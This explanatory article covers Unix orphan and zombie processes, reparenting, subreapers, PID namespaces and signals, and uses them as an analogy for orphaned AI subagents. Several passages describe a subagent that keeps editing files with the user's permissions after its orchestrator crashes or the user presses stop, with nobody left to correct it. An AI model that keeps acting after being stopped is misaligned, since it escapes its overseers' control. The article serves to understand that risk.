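# Orphan and zombie processes in Unix as a model for orphaned AI subagents

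## What are parent and child processes, and what is a subagent?

Every program running on a Unix system has a parent, normally the program that started it. An orphan process is a program that is still running after its parent has ended. A zombie process is what remains of a program that has finished but whose parent has not yet collected its result. Unix has had rules for both since the 1970s, and Linux and macOS inherit them.

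AI agents now raise a similar problem. An agent with a large task can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of it. If the first agent crashes or a user stops it, a subagent may keep working, or its finished result may go unread. An orphaned subagent is one that can still act after the agent that started it has crashed or stopped. Some subagents are Unix processes, so the Unix rules apply to them directly, but for the rest the rules are at most an analogy.

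### Four calls and a shell

*Chapter 1 Operating system interfaces*, from a textbook on the small teaching system xv6, describes the kernel as a special program that provides services to running programs. A running program is called a process. Each process has its own memory, and the kernel gives it a number, the process ID (PID). The kernel also records the PID of each process's parent, called the parent process ID (PPID).

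The kernel requests `fork`, `exec`, `exit` and `wait` cover most of a process's life. Suppose a shell, the program that reads commands from a terminal and runs them, has PID 4100, and a user types `sort names.txt` into it.

The shell first calls `fork`, which makes a near-exact copy of the process that calls it. The original is the parent and the copy is the child. According to the Linux manual page *fork(2)*, their memories have the same content at the time of the fork, but later writes by one don't affect the other. In this example, the child gets PID 4127 and its PPID is 4100. Both processes are now at the same point in the same program. `fork` returns 4127 in the parent and 0 in the child, and the program can use these values to tell the two apart.

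The child then calls `exec`, which replaces the program it is running with a new one that starts with fresh memory, as Debian's *EXECVE(2)* describes. Process 4127 now runs `sort` instead of the shell's code. It keeps its PID, its parent and (normally) its open files, so the sorted names appear on the same terminal. Because creating the process and replacing its program are separate calls, the child still runs shell code between them and can redirect its own input and output, for instance to send the sorted list to a file.

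When `sort` finishes, it calls `exit` with a small number, its exit status. By convention, 0 means success and anything else means failure. Only the lowest 8 bits reach the parent through the usual calls, so the range is 0 to 255. Meanwhile, the shell has called `wait`, which suspends it until a child ends and then returns the child's PID and status. According to the Linux man-pages' *wait(2)*, the status also shows whether the child exited by itself or was killed by a signal, and which signal it was. The shell reads the 0 and prints its next prompt. If the user had typed `&` after the command, the shell would have skipped the `wait` and printed the prompt at once while `sort` ran in the background.

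Only the parent can collect a child's exit status. A process that calls `wait` on another process's child gets an error, and a finished child whose parent never calls `wait` remains a zombie. *POSIX IEEE Std 1003.1 2017 definitions related to processes* collects rules from POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, including the rule that the end of a process does not directly terminate its children. If shell 4100 dies during the sort, `sort` can keep running, and the kernel assigns it a new parent, by default init (PID 1), the first user process.

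### Signals

A signal is a numbered notice that the kernel delivers to a process. One process can send a signal to another with the call `kill`, which, despite its name, can send any signal. The kernel also raises some signals itself, such as SIGCHLD, which it sends to a parent when a child stops or ends. For most signals, a process can choose in advance what happens when one arrives. The Linux man-pages' *signal(7)* gives three options: accept the default action, ignore the signal, or catch it with a handler, a function in the program that runs when the signal arrives.

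SIGTERM (number 15) is the ordinary request for a process to exit. It ends the process by default, but a program can catch it, and a well-written one then saves its work and deletes its temporary files before exiting. A program can also ignore SIGTERM. No process can catch, block or ignore SIGKILL (number 9), which ends the process without running any of its clean-up code. SIGSTOP (number 19 on most machines) also can't be caught, blocked or ignored, but it only suspends the process, which keeps its memory and PID and resumes where it was when it receives SIGCONT.

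Typing `kill 4127` at the prompt sends SIGTERM only to `sort`. A signal sent to one PID does not reach that process's children, although `kill` can also signal a process group, which is a set of processes such as the members of one shell pipeline. Children inherit their parent's signal settings at `fork`. `exec` then resets caught signals to their default action, because the old program's handler functions are gone, and leaves ignored signals ignored.

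### Models, harnesses and subagents

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a command by itself. An AI agent is a model plus a harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls and stores its conversation. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "harness" for the layer around the model that provides tools and manages what the model sees. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* applies the term to both Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent.

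The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, and the model replies with a request, such as to run the project's tests. The harness runs them, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model replies with a finished answer. The harness keeps running between replies, while the model does nothing for this agent.

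An agent can have a tool that starts another agent. The first agent is then called the orchestrator, and the second is called the subagent. According to Anthropic, a subagent in Claude Code normally starts with a fresh context window (the text that a model can take into account) and does not see the orchestrator's conversation. It works from a message describing the task and returns a summary to the orchestrator. Subagents can start their own subagents, by default down to three layers below the main conversation, and a session normally cannot start another once 20 are running. While a subagent works, it treats messages from the agent that launched it as direction, including corrections, and its permission requests go to the user's main session.

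Unlike an orphaned `sort`, which can only go on sorting, an orphaned subagent decides each action as it goes, using whatever files, commands and credentials its harness still gives it. Nobody is there to correct it or tell it that the user has cancelled the task.

### Where a subagent runs

How much of Unix applies to a subagent depends on where its harness runs.

A subagent can be an operating-system process of its own. An orchestrator with shell access can start another agent as it would start `sort`. For example, the command `claude -p` runs Claude Code on a single prompt and then exits. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) builds every agent this way. The Unix rules for parent and child processes then apply literally. The subagent has a PID and a parent, it receives signals, it leaves an exit status, and the kernel assigns it a new parent if the old one dies. The model usually runs on a provider's server,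 where local signals can't reach it. But once SIGKILL has ended the local harness, a reply still on its way from the model has no effect, because the software that would have carried out its tool calls is gone. Commands that the harness had already started are separate processes and may survive it.

A subagent can also be a task inside the orchestrator's own process. Ke puts three common agent frameworks in this class, LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, whose agents are typically objects or coroutines (functions that take turns running) within one program. Such a subagent has no PID, so the kernel cannot signal it separately from the orchestrator. If the process dies, every agent in it dies too, which leaves no orphaned subagent for the kernel to handle. But the orchestrator's loop can fail or end while the process and a subagent's loop keep running. That subagent is an orphan only by analogy,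 and what happens to it depends on the harness's code. For example, Anthropic documents that in Claude Code's non-interactive mode, a background subagent that outlasts the subagent that started it reports to the main conversation instead. This resembles adoption by init, except that the harness does it rather than the kernel. The Unix model applies literally only to the shell commands that these subagents run, because each command is an operating-system process with a parent process.

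The third possibility is a session on a remote server. Anthropic's version, called a cloud session, keeps running after the user closes the laptop because it runs on other machines. The harness is also a process there, and Unix rules may apply to it on its own machine, but they do not apply between machines. A PID is valid only within the kernel that issued it, so the orchestrator's machine has no record of the remote subagent as a child, cannot send it a signal and will never receive its exit status through `wait`. Stopping the subagent requires a network request to the service that runs it, and the service's designers decide whether that request works like SIGTERM or like SIGKILL.

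"Session" and "fork" mean different things in Unix and in Anthropic's documentation. A Unix session is a set of process groups that share at most one controlling terminal, and it usually corresponds to one login. Anthropic uses "session" for a conversation with its own context window, and the background sessions described in *Manage multiple agents with agent view* run with no terminal attached. In Claude Code, a fork is a subagent that inherits the orchestrator's entire conversation, much as the Unix `fork` call gives a child process a copy of its parent's memory. An ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context and a written task, so it looks more like a process just after `exec`.

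### Quine

The most literal version of the comparison is Quine, which independent researcher Hao Ke published in March 2026. Ke complains that existing frameworks rebuild, inside one program, things the operating system already provides, such as isolation and scheduling. Quine instead makes each agent a process and gives each part of an agent a Unix counterpart.

| Part of the agent | Unix counterpart | How it behaves |
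|---|---|---|
| Identity | PID | Unique on the machine while the process exists |
| Mission | `argv`, the arguments on the command line | Fixed when the agent starts |
| Material to work on | Standard input | Separate from the mission, so data and instructions arrive by different routes |
| Deliverable | Standard output | Can feed the next program in a pipeline |
| Outcome | Exit status | 0 for success, above 0 for failure |
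| Working memory | Process memory | Disappears at `exec` or `exit` |
| Short notes | Environment variables | Survive `exec`; children get a copy |
| Long-term memory | Files | Outlast the process |
| Delegation | `fork` | Creates a child agent with its own mission |
| Renewal | `exec` | Clears the conversation but keeps the PID |

The runtime has two parts, a host and a guest. The host is a local process, written in about 3,100 lines of Go, that keeps the conversation, runs commands and manages child processes. The guest is a remote language model that retains nothing between calls. The host gives the model four tools: `sh` (run a shell command), `fork`, `exec` and `exit`. There is no separate `wait` tool, but `fork` can block until the child is done.

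Ke reports trial runs as evidence that the design works, not as benchmarks. In one, an agent had 8 turns to find the one file with non-random content among 1,000. It forked 10 workers, some of which forked again, for a total of 36 agent sessions on three levels. In another, an agent reading 178,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) called `exec` on itself nine times, passing notes forward through its environment variables each time its context filled up.

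The mapping is inexact in places, despite the shared names. Unix `fork` copies the parent's memory, whereas a Quine child starts with a new mission and a fresh context, so the tool corresponds to `fork` followed by `exec`. More important for orphans, Ke incorrectly lists child processes among the resources that `exit` releases if the parent does not wait for them. POSIX has no such rule, and a Quine agent whose parent exits early will keep working unless something else ends it.

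Ke acknowledges that the process model has limits. An operating system can restrict which files a process may open, but Ke argues that an agent also needs surroundings that fit its task. A debugging agent should see logs and failing tests, while a planning agent should see deadlines and the people responsible. Unix permissions can't express this kind of relevance. Processes also only move forward, and restoring a file or restarting a container is a crude way to go back. An agent that abandons a failed attempt should be able to undo its edits and still remember why the attempt failed, which Ke calls "rollback without amnesia". The paper briefly mentions two further gaps, that an agent's reasoning is opaque to the system running it and that the model covers only a single machine. Ke concludes that processes are a sound basis for executing agents but an incomplete one for cognition.

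## What happens to a running process when its parent dies?

When a process's parent dies, the process keeps running and the kernel gives it a new parent. Under POSIX, the end of a process does not directly end its children. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *_Exit(3p)* describes the new parent only as an "implementation-defined system process", so it can differ between operating systems. Historically, it was init, according to the notes that accompany the rule. *A Survey of Unix Init Schemes* (Royon and Frénot, 2007) describes init as the program that the kernel launches at boot, which then starts all the others and clears away zombies.

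The death of a parent process, such as a shell, does not directly kill its children, whether the parent exits normally or is killed with SIGKILL. But it can trigger a hangup signal, which kills some children.

### Reparenting step by step

Shell 4100 from the earlier example is running under a terminal program with PID 4012. The user has typed `sort names.txt > sorted.txt &`, so `sort` runs in the background as process 4127 and writes to a file. A second background command, `date`, has just finished as process 4130, but the shell hasn't collected its exit status. Someone then kills the shell with SIGKILL. On a system where init adopts every orphan, the kernel's records change as follows.

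| PID | Program | PPID before | State before | PPID after | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4100 | shell | 4012 | sleeping | 4012 | zombie, until the terminal program collects its status |
| 4127 | `sort` | 4100 | running | 1 | running |
| 4130 | `date` | 4100 | zombie | 1 | zombie, until init collects its status |

Both children move, including the one that has already finished. The shell's own PPID stays the same, because its parent is still alive.

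The Linux source code, which the TOMOYO project hosts in a searchable copy, shows the order of events:

1. The kernel releases the dying shell's memory and closes its open files.
2. It picks one adopter for all of the shell's children.
3. It writes the adopter into each child's record as the new parent. If a child has asked for a signal on its parent's death, the kernel sends it now.
4. It sets the signal that each child will send when it ends to SIGCHLD. Linux allows a program to create a child that reports its end with some other signal, which could harm an adopter that wasn't expecting it. A comment in the code explains: "We don't want people slaying init."
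5. If a child is already a zombie, the kernel notifies the adopter.
6. It checks whether the death has orphaned a process group with stopped members, which would call for a hangup signal.
7. It turns the shell itself into a zombie and notifies the terminal program.

`sort` keeps its PID and continues from the same instruction. It receives no notice of its parent's death unless it registered for one in advance or the hangup rules apply. It can find out by calling `getppid`. According to the Linux man-pages' *getpid(2)*, this call returns the PID of the process that created the caller or, if that process is dead, the PID of the process that adopted the caller.

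### Who adopts the orphan

Linux tries the candidates for adopter in this order:

1. another living thread of the dead parent;
2. the nearest living ancestor that has marked itself as a subreaper;
3. the init of the parent's PID namespace, which on a machine without containers is simply PID 1.

A process can have several threads, which are separate lines of execution that share its memory, and Linux records which thread created a child. If that thread ends while the process keeps running, Linux has to record a new parent thread for its children, so it first looks for another living thread in the same process. McGrath explains in the message accompanying a kernel change that an earlier version tried only the process's leading thread and orphaned the children if that thread was dead. Since the change, children leave the process only when it has no living threads. A child that moves from one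 thread to another isn't an orphan, and its PPID stays the same because all the threads of a process share one PID.

A subreaper, a more recent addition, is a process that inherits its orphaned descendants. Sievers (2012), in *[PATCH] prctl*, resubmitted a kernel change by Lennart Poettering that allows this. A process becomes a subreaper by calling `prctl`, which changes a process's settings, with the option `PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER`. Poettering calls the result a "sort of 'sub-init'".

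The change solved a problem for service managers, programs that start background services and keep track of them. Many services detach from whatever launched them by starting a child, which starts the real service and then exits. This deliberately orphans the real service. Under the old rule, PID 1 adopted it, so the service manager got no SIGCHLD when the service ended and couldn't collect its exit status. A service manager that is a subreaper gets the signal and can collect the status. The kernel also won't give the service's PID to another process until the manager has called `wait`.

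Poettering illustrated the difference with output from `ps`, the command that lists processes. The example was D-Bus, a message system that also starts services on demand. The services it had started appeared beside it before the change and underneath it afterward. The other program planned to use the feature was the per-user instance of systemd, which manages the services of one user's login. Systemd is the init program on most Linux distributions today.

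To find a subreaper, the kernel searches upwards from the dead process's parent, skipping any subreaper that is exiting. If the terminal program in the example descends from a systemd user instance with PID 1620, `sort` and `date` get the PPID 1620, not 1. The kernel considers only ancestors, so one user's orphans can end up with different parents. A shell started over a remote login normally descends from the login service, not the user instance, so its orphans go to PID 1.

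### Why "orphans always go to PID 1" is wrong

Many descriptions of Unix still name PID 1 as the only process that adopts orphans. *UNIX Orphan and Zombie Processes* (Dondero, 2008), a teaching diagram from Princeton, includes the step "Process 1 adopts child". That was a fair description of Linux in 2008, four years before Sievers sent the subreaper patch. Linux has since changed, and its man-pages' *_exit(3)* lists the adopter as init or the nearest subreaper. FreeBSD and DragonFly BSD also have subreapers.

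A program can break if it assumes that process 1 always adopts orphans. Michael Kerrisk's *orphan.c* (2013), a short demonstration of reparenting, forks a child and then the parent exits. The child calls `getppid` every tenth of a second until it returns 1, then prints that it is an orphan and exits. If a subreaper adopts the child, `getppid` may never return 1, and the child keeps checking without detecting that it has been orphaned. In April 2022, Kerrisk added a comment under the program warning that it doesn't work as shown on systems running systemd.

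The fix is to test whether the parent has changed, regardless of which process is the new parent. In Kerrisk's *make_orphans.c* (2022), the parent stores its own PID before it forks, and the child waits until `getppid` returns a different value. If the child instead looked up its parent's PID after starting, the parent might already be dead. The child would then record the adopter's PID as the original and wait for a change that had already happened.

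Experienced developers have made the same mistake. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: Propagating parent PID to ./run*, Laurent Bercot (2022), who maintains the service supervision programs in s6, admitted to having thought POSIX guaranteed that orphans would be reparented to PID 1. Bercot blamed systemd for departing from what every other Unix did and called subreapers "actively harmful" unless they come with PID namespaces. However, the wording of POSIX allows subreapers.

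A program has no standard way to find out in advance which process will adopt its orphans. The Perl developers ran into this problem when they wrote a test for `getppid`. Their test creates two orphans and checks that both get the same new parent, and that this parent isn't the test itself. It also allows for containers, where `getppid` can return 0.

A harness that runs as its own process could use the same check to detect that its orchestrator has exited. If its developers copied the old test for PID 1, the check would work on some machines and fail silently on others.

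### PID namespaces

A PID namespace is a set of processes with its own numbering, which starts at 1. Containers, which run a program in isolation on a shared kernel, commonly use PID namespaces. According to the Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*, the first process in a new namespace serves as its init and adopts the namespace's orphans. Namespaces can nest up to 32 deep, and a process has a separate PID at each level where it is visible. The same process might have PID 3 inside its container and PID 9151 on the host.

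In the commit message for the kernel change that gave each namespace its own adopter, Bhattiprolu explains that orphans would otherwise end up in the parent namespace, and containers would lose the usual arrangement in which PID 1 collects orphans. Kerrisk (2013), in *Namespaces in operation, part 4*, ran `orphan.c` in a new namespace under a very small init, with the parent as PID 2 and the child as PID 3. When process 2 exited, process 3 detected that its PPID was 1, printed its message and exited. The init logged both exits. The original test for PID 1 worked because the adopter was PID 1.

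The death of a namespace's init has a much harsher effect than the death of an ordinary parent. The kernel sends SIGKILL to every other process in the namespace, and nobody can start a new process there. (If the init of the whole machine dies, Linux stops with a kernel panic and the message "Attempted to kill init!") To prevent accidents, the kernel blocks signals from other processes in the namespace unless init has installed a handler for them. No process can install a handler for SIGKILL, so a SIGKILL from inside the namespace has no effect on init. A SIGKILL from an ancestor namespace, such as the host's, always kills it.

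When subagents run as processes in a container, their fate after the orchestrator dies depends on which process is PID 1, even if the agents and their instructions are identical. If the orchestrator's harness is PID 1, its death kills every subagent in the container at once, with no chance to save their work. If PID 1 is a small init program and the orchestrator is its child, the subagents keep running after the orchestrator dies, and the init program becomes their new parent.

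The one exception to adoption inside the namespace is a child that a host process starts in an already running container. If the parent dies, a process in the parent's namespace, rather than the container's init, adopts the child. The child still belongs to the container's namespace, so it is killed with the rest when the container's init dies.

### What an orphan keeps

Reparenting changes almost nothing about the orphan except its parent. *POSIX IEEE Std 1003.1 2017 definitions related to processes* lists what belongs to a live process besides its memory, and an orphan keeps all of it apart from the PPID:

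- its PID, process group and session;
- its user and group IDs, which determine what it may read, change or signal;
- its current working directory and root directory;
- its open files, including network connections;
- its file mode creation mask, which sets the default permissions on files it creates.

When a process ends, the kernel releases only that process's own access to shared files and memory. If the shell and `sort` have the same file open and the shell dies, `sort` can keep using the file. It can also keep using any memory the two shared.

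A subagent started with `claude -p` would therefore lose very little. Its harness still has the conversation in memory and can receive a pending reply from the model over the open connection. It still runs in the project's directory with the user's permissions. It can keep asking the model for the next step and carrying it out until the task ends or it reaches its usage limits.

Pipes are the main exception, because a pipe needs a process at each end. If the dead parent held the only writing end of a pipe that the orphan reads from, the orphan reads whatever is left and then reaches the end of the input. If the parent held the only reading end of a pipe that the orphan writes to, the orphan's next write triggers the signal SIGPIPE, which kills the orphan by default. If the orphan ignores SIGPIPE, the write returns an error instead.

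A broken pipe can end an orphaned subagent, but perhaps very late. An orchestrator often reads a subagent's report through a pipe. If the subagent prints nothing until the report is ready, it can edit files for an hour after the orchestrator dies and fail only when it tries to print the report. A subagent that prints its progress would encounter the broken pipe much sooner, while one that writes its output to a file instead would never encounter it.

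### What adoption provides

In Unix, adoption gives an orphan only a parent that can collect its exit status. If the new parent works correctly, it calls `wait` when the orphan ends, so the orphan doesn't stay a zombie. The new parent usually doesn't pass the status on. Poettering pointed out, in the message that Sievers re-sent, that all information about such a process is lost once PID 1 has cleaned up after it.

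Init does not take over the old parent's other work. It has no record of why `sort` was running or who wanted the sorted names, and it doesn't send more input or read the output. It could send `sort` a signal, but so could any process with permission, and nothing would normally prompt init to do so. A service manager acting as subreaper may do more, such as restart a failed service. It can do this because it started the service and has a record of what the service is for, which it would not get from adoption alone.

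A new process can't make itself the orphan's parent either. If the user restarts the shell, the new shell has a different PID and isn't the parent of `sort`, so calling `wait` for process 4127 returns an error. The same applies to an orchestrator that crashes and restarts. Even if its old subagents are still running on the same machine under the same user, the new orchestrator can't collect their exit statuses. It would have to find them and their results another way, such as through a file that lists each subagent's PID and task.

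If a harness hands a subagent running inside the orchestrator's process to another agent, the harness's developers could give the new agent the original task and a way to send corrections, which is far more than init provides for `sort`. They could also have the new agent do only what init does, which is note that the subagent has finished.

### Why Unix lets children live

POSIX gives no reason for this rule, but the way programs use it suggests one. Parents often exit normally. The services that Poettering described depend on outliving their launcher, which exits because its job is done. If the kernel killed the children of every process that exited, programs couldn't start services this way. A user can also kill an unwanted orphan later, but nobody can recover the memory of a process that the kernel killed by mistake. Some other operating systems end orphans immediately. Linux lets programs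 opt in to this through PID namespaces or a signal on the parent's death.

The rule can leave two copies of a service running, a problem that came up in the exchange with Bercot. If a supervisor crashes, its service keeps running as an orphan. When the supervisor restarts, it finds no child of its own and launches the service again. Bercot's correspondent called the second copy an "evil twin". Bercot answered that a well-written service locks some resource when it starts. The second copy can't get the lock, so it either waits or exits and tries again a second later, until an administrator kills the first. Bercot preferred this to having the supervisor kill the old copy automatically, because the service stays available in the meantime.

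Subagents could be duplicated in the same way as orphaned processes. An orchestrator that restarts and reassigns its tasks may put a second subagent to work on files that the first is still editing. A lock on the working directory would prevent this if every harness respected it.

The argument for letting children keep running after their parent dies is weaker for subagents in one respect. A user may well want a half-finished subagent to complete its work after a crash, but probably not after pressing stop. The reparenting rule is the same in both cases, so a subagent that should survive only a crash needs some other way to distinguish them.

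## Why does a finished process linger as a zombie?

A finished process lingers because the kernel has to keep its exit status until the parent collects it. When the process exits, the kernel closes its files and frees its memory but keeps a small record, which according to the Linux man-pages holds the PID, the exit status and some figures on resource use. The process is then a zombie until its parent calls `wait`, when the kernel gives the parent the status and deletes the record.

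Unix user Randolph Herber calls the record a "death certificate" in a 1990s note preserved as *UNIX Concepts* (2017). The `ps` command marks zombie processes `<defunct>`.

### Why the kernel keeps the record

A parent and its child run independently, so the parent may be busy when the child ends. If the kernel threw everything away at exit, a parent that called `wait` afterward would find nothing. Because the kernel keeps the record, the parent gets the same answer whether it calls `wait` before or after the child ends.

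The record also keeps the PID occupied. The kernel assigns PIDs from a limited range, and when it reaches the top it starts again from the bottom, reusing numbers that have become free. *Rethinking race-free process signaling* (Corbet, 2019) explains that a program can hold the PID of a process that has ended, and then send a signal to whatever process has that number now. Attackers can exploit this, and the kernel developer Jann Horn pointed to real vulnerabilities that came from it.

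Suppose a shell starts `sort` as process 4127 and is set to send it a kill signal if it runs for more than a minute. `sort` finishes after 50 seconds. If PID 4127 became free at that moment, the kernel could give it to an unrelated program, which would then receive the signal ten seconds later. But the shell hasn't called `wait`, so the zombie still holds the PID and the signal has no effect.

Only the parent has this protection, because only the parent decides when to call `wait`. Any other program that has recorded 4127 can't tell when the kernel will reassign the number. A restarted orchestrator has this problem if it looks up its old subagents in a file of PIDs. Init may have collected a finished subagent hours ago, and its PID could now belong to the user's text editor. The file should therefore also record something that identifies the process, such as its start time.

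### Pidfds

Linux has a more reliable way to refer to a process, called a pidfd. A file descriptor is the number a program uses for a file it has open, and a pidfd is a file descriptor that refers to a process instead. Linux 5.1 added a call that sends a signal through a pidfd. The Linux man-pages' *pidfd_send_signal(2)* describes the pidfd as a stable reference because the call fails once the process has ended and its parent has collected its status, even if another process now has the same PID. A program that isn't the parent can also use a pidfd to find out when the process ends, though it can't collect the exit status that way.

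Opening a pidfd can still run into PID reuse, because `pidfd_open` takes a PID, which the kernel may have given to another process just before the call. According to the Linux man-pages' *pidfd_open(2)*, a parent can safely open a pidfd for its own child provided that no other part of the program has already reaped the child and that the parent hasn't told the kernel to discard its children's statuses. Otherwise, the parent should have the kernel create the pidfd together with the child, using an option to `clone`, the Linux call that underlies `fork`.

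A pidfd does not reserve the PID of the process it refers to. A reader commenting on Corbet's article asked why not, since existing tools would then work. Another replied that 32 processes with 1,024 pidfds each could then use up all 32,768 PIDs in the default range. A third pointed out that anyone can already do the same by accumulating zombies.

### Four ways it can go

How long a zombie lasts depends on what its parent is doing.

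If the parent is already waiting when the child exits, as a shell usually is for a command typed at a prompt, the zombie is gone almost at once.

**The parent is busy.** The user ran `sort` in the background, and the shell is doing something else when `sort` finishes. The kernel sends the shell SIGCHLD, but `sort` remains a zombie until the shell next calls `wait`, which then returns immediately. A parent that must not block can call `waitpid` with the `WNOHANG` option, which makes the call return 0 if no child has finished. If several children end close together, the parent may receive only one SIGCHLD, so it should keep calling `waitpid` until it has collected them all.

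If the parent never waits for a child that has exited, the zombie lasts as long as the parent does. Nobody will notice this in a program that runs for a few seconds, but in a server that runs for months, each child that exits adds another zombie.

**The parent dies first.** The zombie disappears when its new parent calls `wait`, like `date` in the earlier example.

### Why SIGKILL does nothing

SIGKILL has no effect on a zombie because the kernel has already stopped running the process and freed what it was using. *make_zombie.c* (Kerrisk, 2024) demonstrates this with a child that exits at once and a parent that doesn't call `wait`. The parent lists the zombie with `ps`, sends it SIGKILL, pauses for three seconds and runs `ps` again, which still shows the zombie.

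The `kill` call nevertheless reports success. Some older systems returned a "no such process" error instead. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *kill(3p)* does not allow that error, because under POSIX a process's lifetime includes its time as a zombie. A parent therefore has to use `waitpid` or `waitid` to test whether a child has finished, rather than signal 0, which checks that a process exists without delivering a signal. A harness that relied on signal 0 would keep listing a finished subagent as running until something collected its exit status.

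Killing the parent clears the zombie, because the zombie then gets a new parent that calls `wait`, but this often does more harm than leaving it alone. The exit status and the parent's unfinished work are lost. Any other children still running become orphans, so the user may have replaced a harmless process table entry with programs that nobody is supervising.

### What zombies cost, and how to avoid them

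A zombie uses no processor time and almost no memory, but it holds a PID. On Linux, the setting `pid_max` limits the total number of processes and threads. The Linux man-pages' *proc_sys_kernel(5)* gives a default of 32,768 and, on 64-bit systems, a maximum of 2^22 (4,194,304). Many machines now use the maximum because systemd's *50-pid-max.conf* sets it to make PID collisions less likely.

A program that left one zombie a minute would use up the smaller range in about 23 days and the larger one in about eight years. Once no PIDs are left, no new process can start, including the `ps` an administrator would run to find the cause. A container can run out of PIDs much sooner than its host. In *Merge tag 'kernel-6.14-rc1.pid'*, Torvalds accepted a change that lets each PID namespace have its own lower limit.

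A parent that doesn't need its children's exit statuses can opt out of receiving them in advance, by setting SIGCHLD to be ignored or by setting the `SA_NOCLDWAIT` flag. The POSIX Programmer's Manual specifies that when a child then exits, the kernel discards its status and ends its lifetime immediately, so no zombie forms. If the parent calls `wait` anyway, the call blocks until all its children have ended and then fails.

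The default action for SIGCHLD is to ignore it, but a parent that leaves the default in place still gets zombies. Only an explicit request to ignore the signal prevents them.

Opting out also means losing the exit status and the reserved PID. That may suit a server whose helpers report nothing useful, but it would be a poor choice for an orchestrator that has to check whether its subagents succeeded. A program can also inherit the setting by accident, because ignored signals stay ignored across `exec` on Linux. If a program that ignores SIGCHLD starts a harness, the harness's own `wait` calls may fail unless it resets the signal first.

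### Orphans are not zombies

People writing about AI agents often call an agent a "zombie" if it keeps working after the user thinks it has stopped. In Unix terms, that agent is still a running process, not a zombie, and it is an orphan if its parent has died.

| | Orphan | Zombie |
|---|---|---|
| Has it finished? | No | Yes |
| Original parent | Dead | Usually alive, but hasn't called `wait` |
| What it can do | Anything it could do before | Nothing |
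| What it uses | Processor time, memory, open files, a PID | A PID and a small kernel record |
| Effect of SIGKILL | Ends it | None |
| What removes it | It finishes or a signal ends it, and its new parent then reaps it | Its parent calls `wait`, or dies and leaves that to a new parent |

An orphaned process becomes a zombie when it finishes and stays one until its new parent reaps it, which normally takes only a moment.

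Mistaking a running agent for a zombie matters because the remedies differ. Someone who finds a "zombie agent" still editing files should send it a signal, but a process marked `<defunct>` has already exited, so they should look for the bug in its parent instead. For subagents that don't have their own process, the nearest equivalent of a zombie is one that has finished but whose report nobody has read.

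### When the application is PID 1

The kernel automatically reassigns orphans to PID 1, but the program running as PID 1 has to collect their exit statuses. A normal init does this in a loop. In a container, PID 1 is often the application itself, and most applications wait only for the children they started.

Killing the parent is not an option when the parent is PID 1. In that case, Herber's note advises that "rebooting is the only solution". In a container, the equivalent is restarting the container, which kills every process in it.

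Developers sometimes run an application as PID 1 on purpose. GitLab's *Use a lightweight init daemon to prevent zombie processes* describes how GitLab moved its programs to PID 1 so that they would receive SIGTERM when the container shut down. The programs got the signal, but they also became responsible for adopting and reaping orphans.

The usual remedy is a very small init. Yelp (2016) released one called dumb-init, which runs as PID 1, starts the application as roughly PID 2, forwards signals and reaps zombies. Tini is similar and can also register as a subreaper if another process has to be PID 1.

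### The Vellum assistant

Vellum's AI assistant had this problem in 2026. The assistant runs shell commands, and in Vellum's managed containers its main program, a long-running background process built on the JavaScript runtime Bun, is PID 1. devin-ai-integration (2026), in *[ATL-746] fix(daemon): reap orphaned subprocesses reparented to PID 1* reports roughly 120 zombies, which Vellum confirmed by counting them in a live container. The listed author is the GitHub account of Devin, an AI coding agent. A human developer reviewed its fix and merged it on June 4.

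The daemon's method of stopping commands was correct. It started each command in a process group of its own, and if the command timed out or the user aborted it, the daemon sent SIGKILL to the whole group. Take a command in which `bash` runs `git`, and `git` starts a helper to transfer data:

1. The daemon sends SIGKILL to the group, and all three processes die.
2. Bun reaps `bash`, which it started itself.
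3. `git` and its helper have lost their parents, so the kernel gives them to PID 1, which is the daemon.
4. Bun doesn't know about these two and never calls `wait` for them, so they stay zombies.

Every process that should have died had died, but as devin-ai-integration put it, "killing ≠ reaping". According to an earlier log message in the daemon, orphans were expected to go to PID 1, but nothing there collected them.

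A loop that calls `waitpid` for any finished child would remove the zombies, but it would interfere with the code that already collects the daemon's own children. If the loop collected one of them first, the other code would get an error instead of the exit status, and the part of the daemon waiting for that child's command would hang.

To avoid this, Devin's reaper scans every 60 seconds for zombies whose parent is the daemon and reaps only those it also saw on the previous scan. Zombies left by processes the daemon itself started normally disappear within milliseconds, so one that lasts a full minute almost certainly has nothing else waiting to reap it. Each zombie the reaper collects therefore stays for between one and two minutes, which is harmless at these numbers.

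The original recommendation in the ticket was to run Tini as PID 1, a change of about two lines. Devin rejected it because Vellum runs its containers with Kubernetes, and its Kubernetes configuration overrides the start command in the container image. Adding Tini to the image's start command would have had no effect, and the fix was required not to change how the container starts.

The evidence for the fix comes from tests, including one in which the test process becomes a subreaper to imitate PID 1. The pull request predicts that the count in a live container will fall to about zero, but doesn't report a measurement. The reaper is also off by default, at the reviewer's request, so the merged code stops no leaks until someone turns it on.

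Devin also considered sending SIGTERM first and SIGKILL only after a delay. `git` could then reap its own helper before exiting, which would leave fewer orphans. Devin put this off as an optional improvement, because a command that hangs and ignores SIGTERM would still need SIGKILL, and the daemon would still inherit its descendants.

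## Which processes does a hangup signal reach?

Which processes receive the hangup signal, SIGHUP, depends on what caused it. When a terminal disconnects, the kernel sends SIGHUP to the shell that was using it, and many shells pass it on to the programs they started. When the shell itself dies, the kernel sends SIGHUP to the programs in the foreground. Suspended programs also get it if no shell is left to resume them. When an ordinary parent dies, its child gets no signal.

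### Process groups and sessions

A process group is a set of processes that a single signal can reach. In an example from the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, the shell runs `ls | wc` by creating two processes and putting both in one new group. The process group ID is the PID of the group's leader, which is normally the first process in the group.

A new process joins its parent's group and stays there when it calls `exec`. A command and everything it starts therefore share a group unless one of them moves. A parent can move a child to another group, but only before the child calls `exec`, so the shell does it between `fork` and `exec`. A group exists as long as it has any member, so it can outlast its leader.

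A session is a set of process groups, usually everything that runs in one login or one terminal window. A process starts a new session by calling `setsid`, which makes it the session leader. According to The Open Group (2024), which publishes POSIX, sessions exist for job control, which lets a user suspend a program and resume it later.

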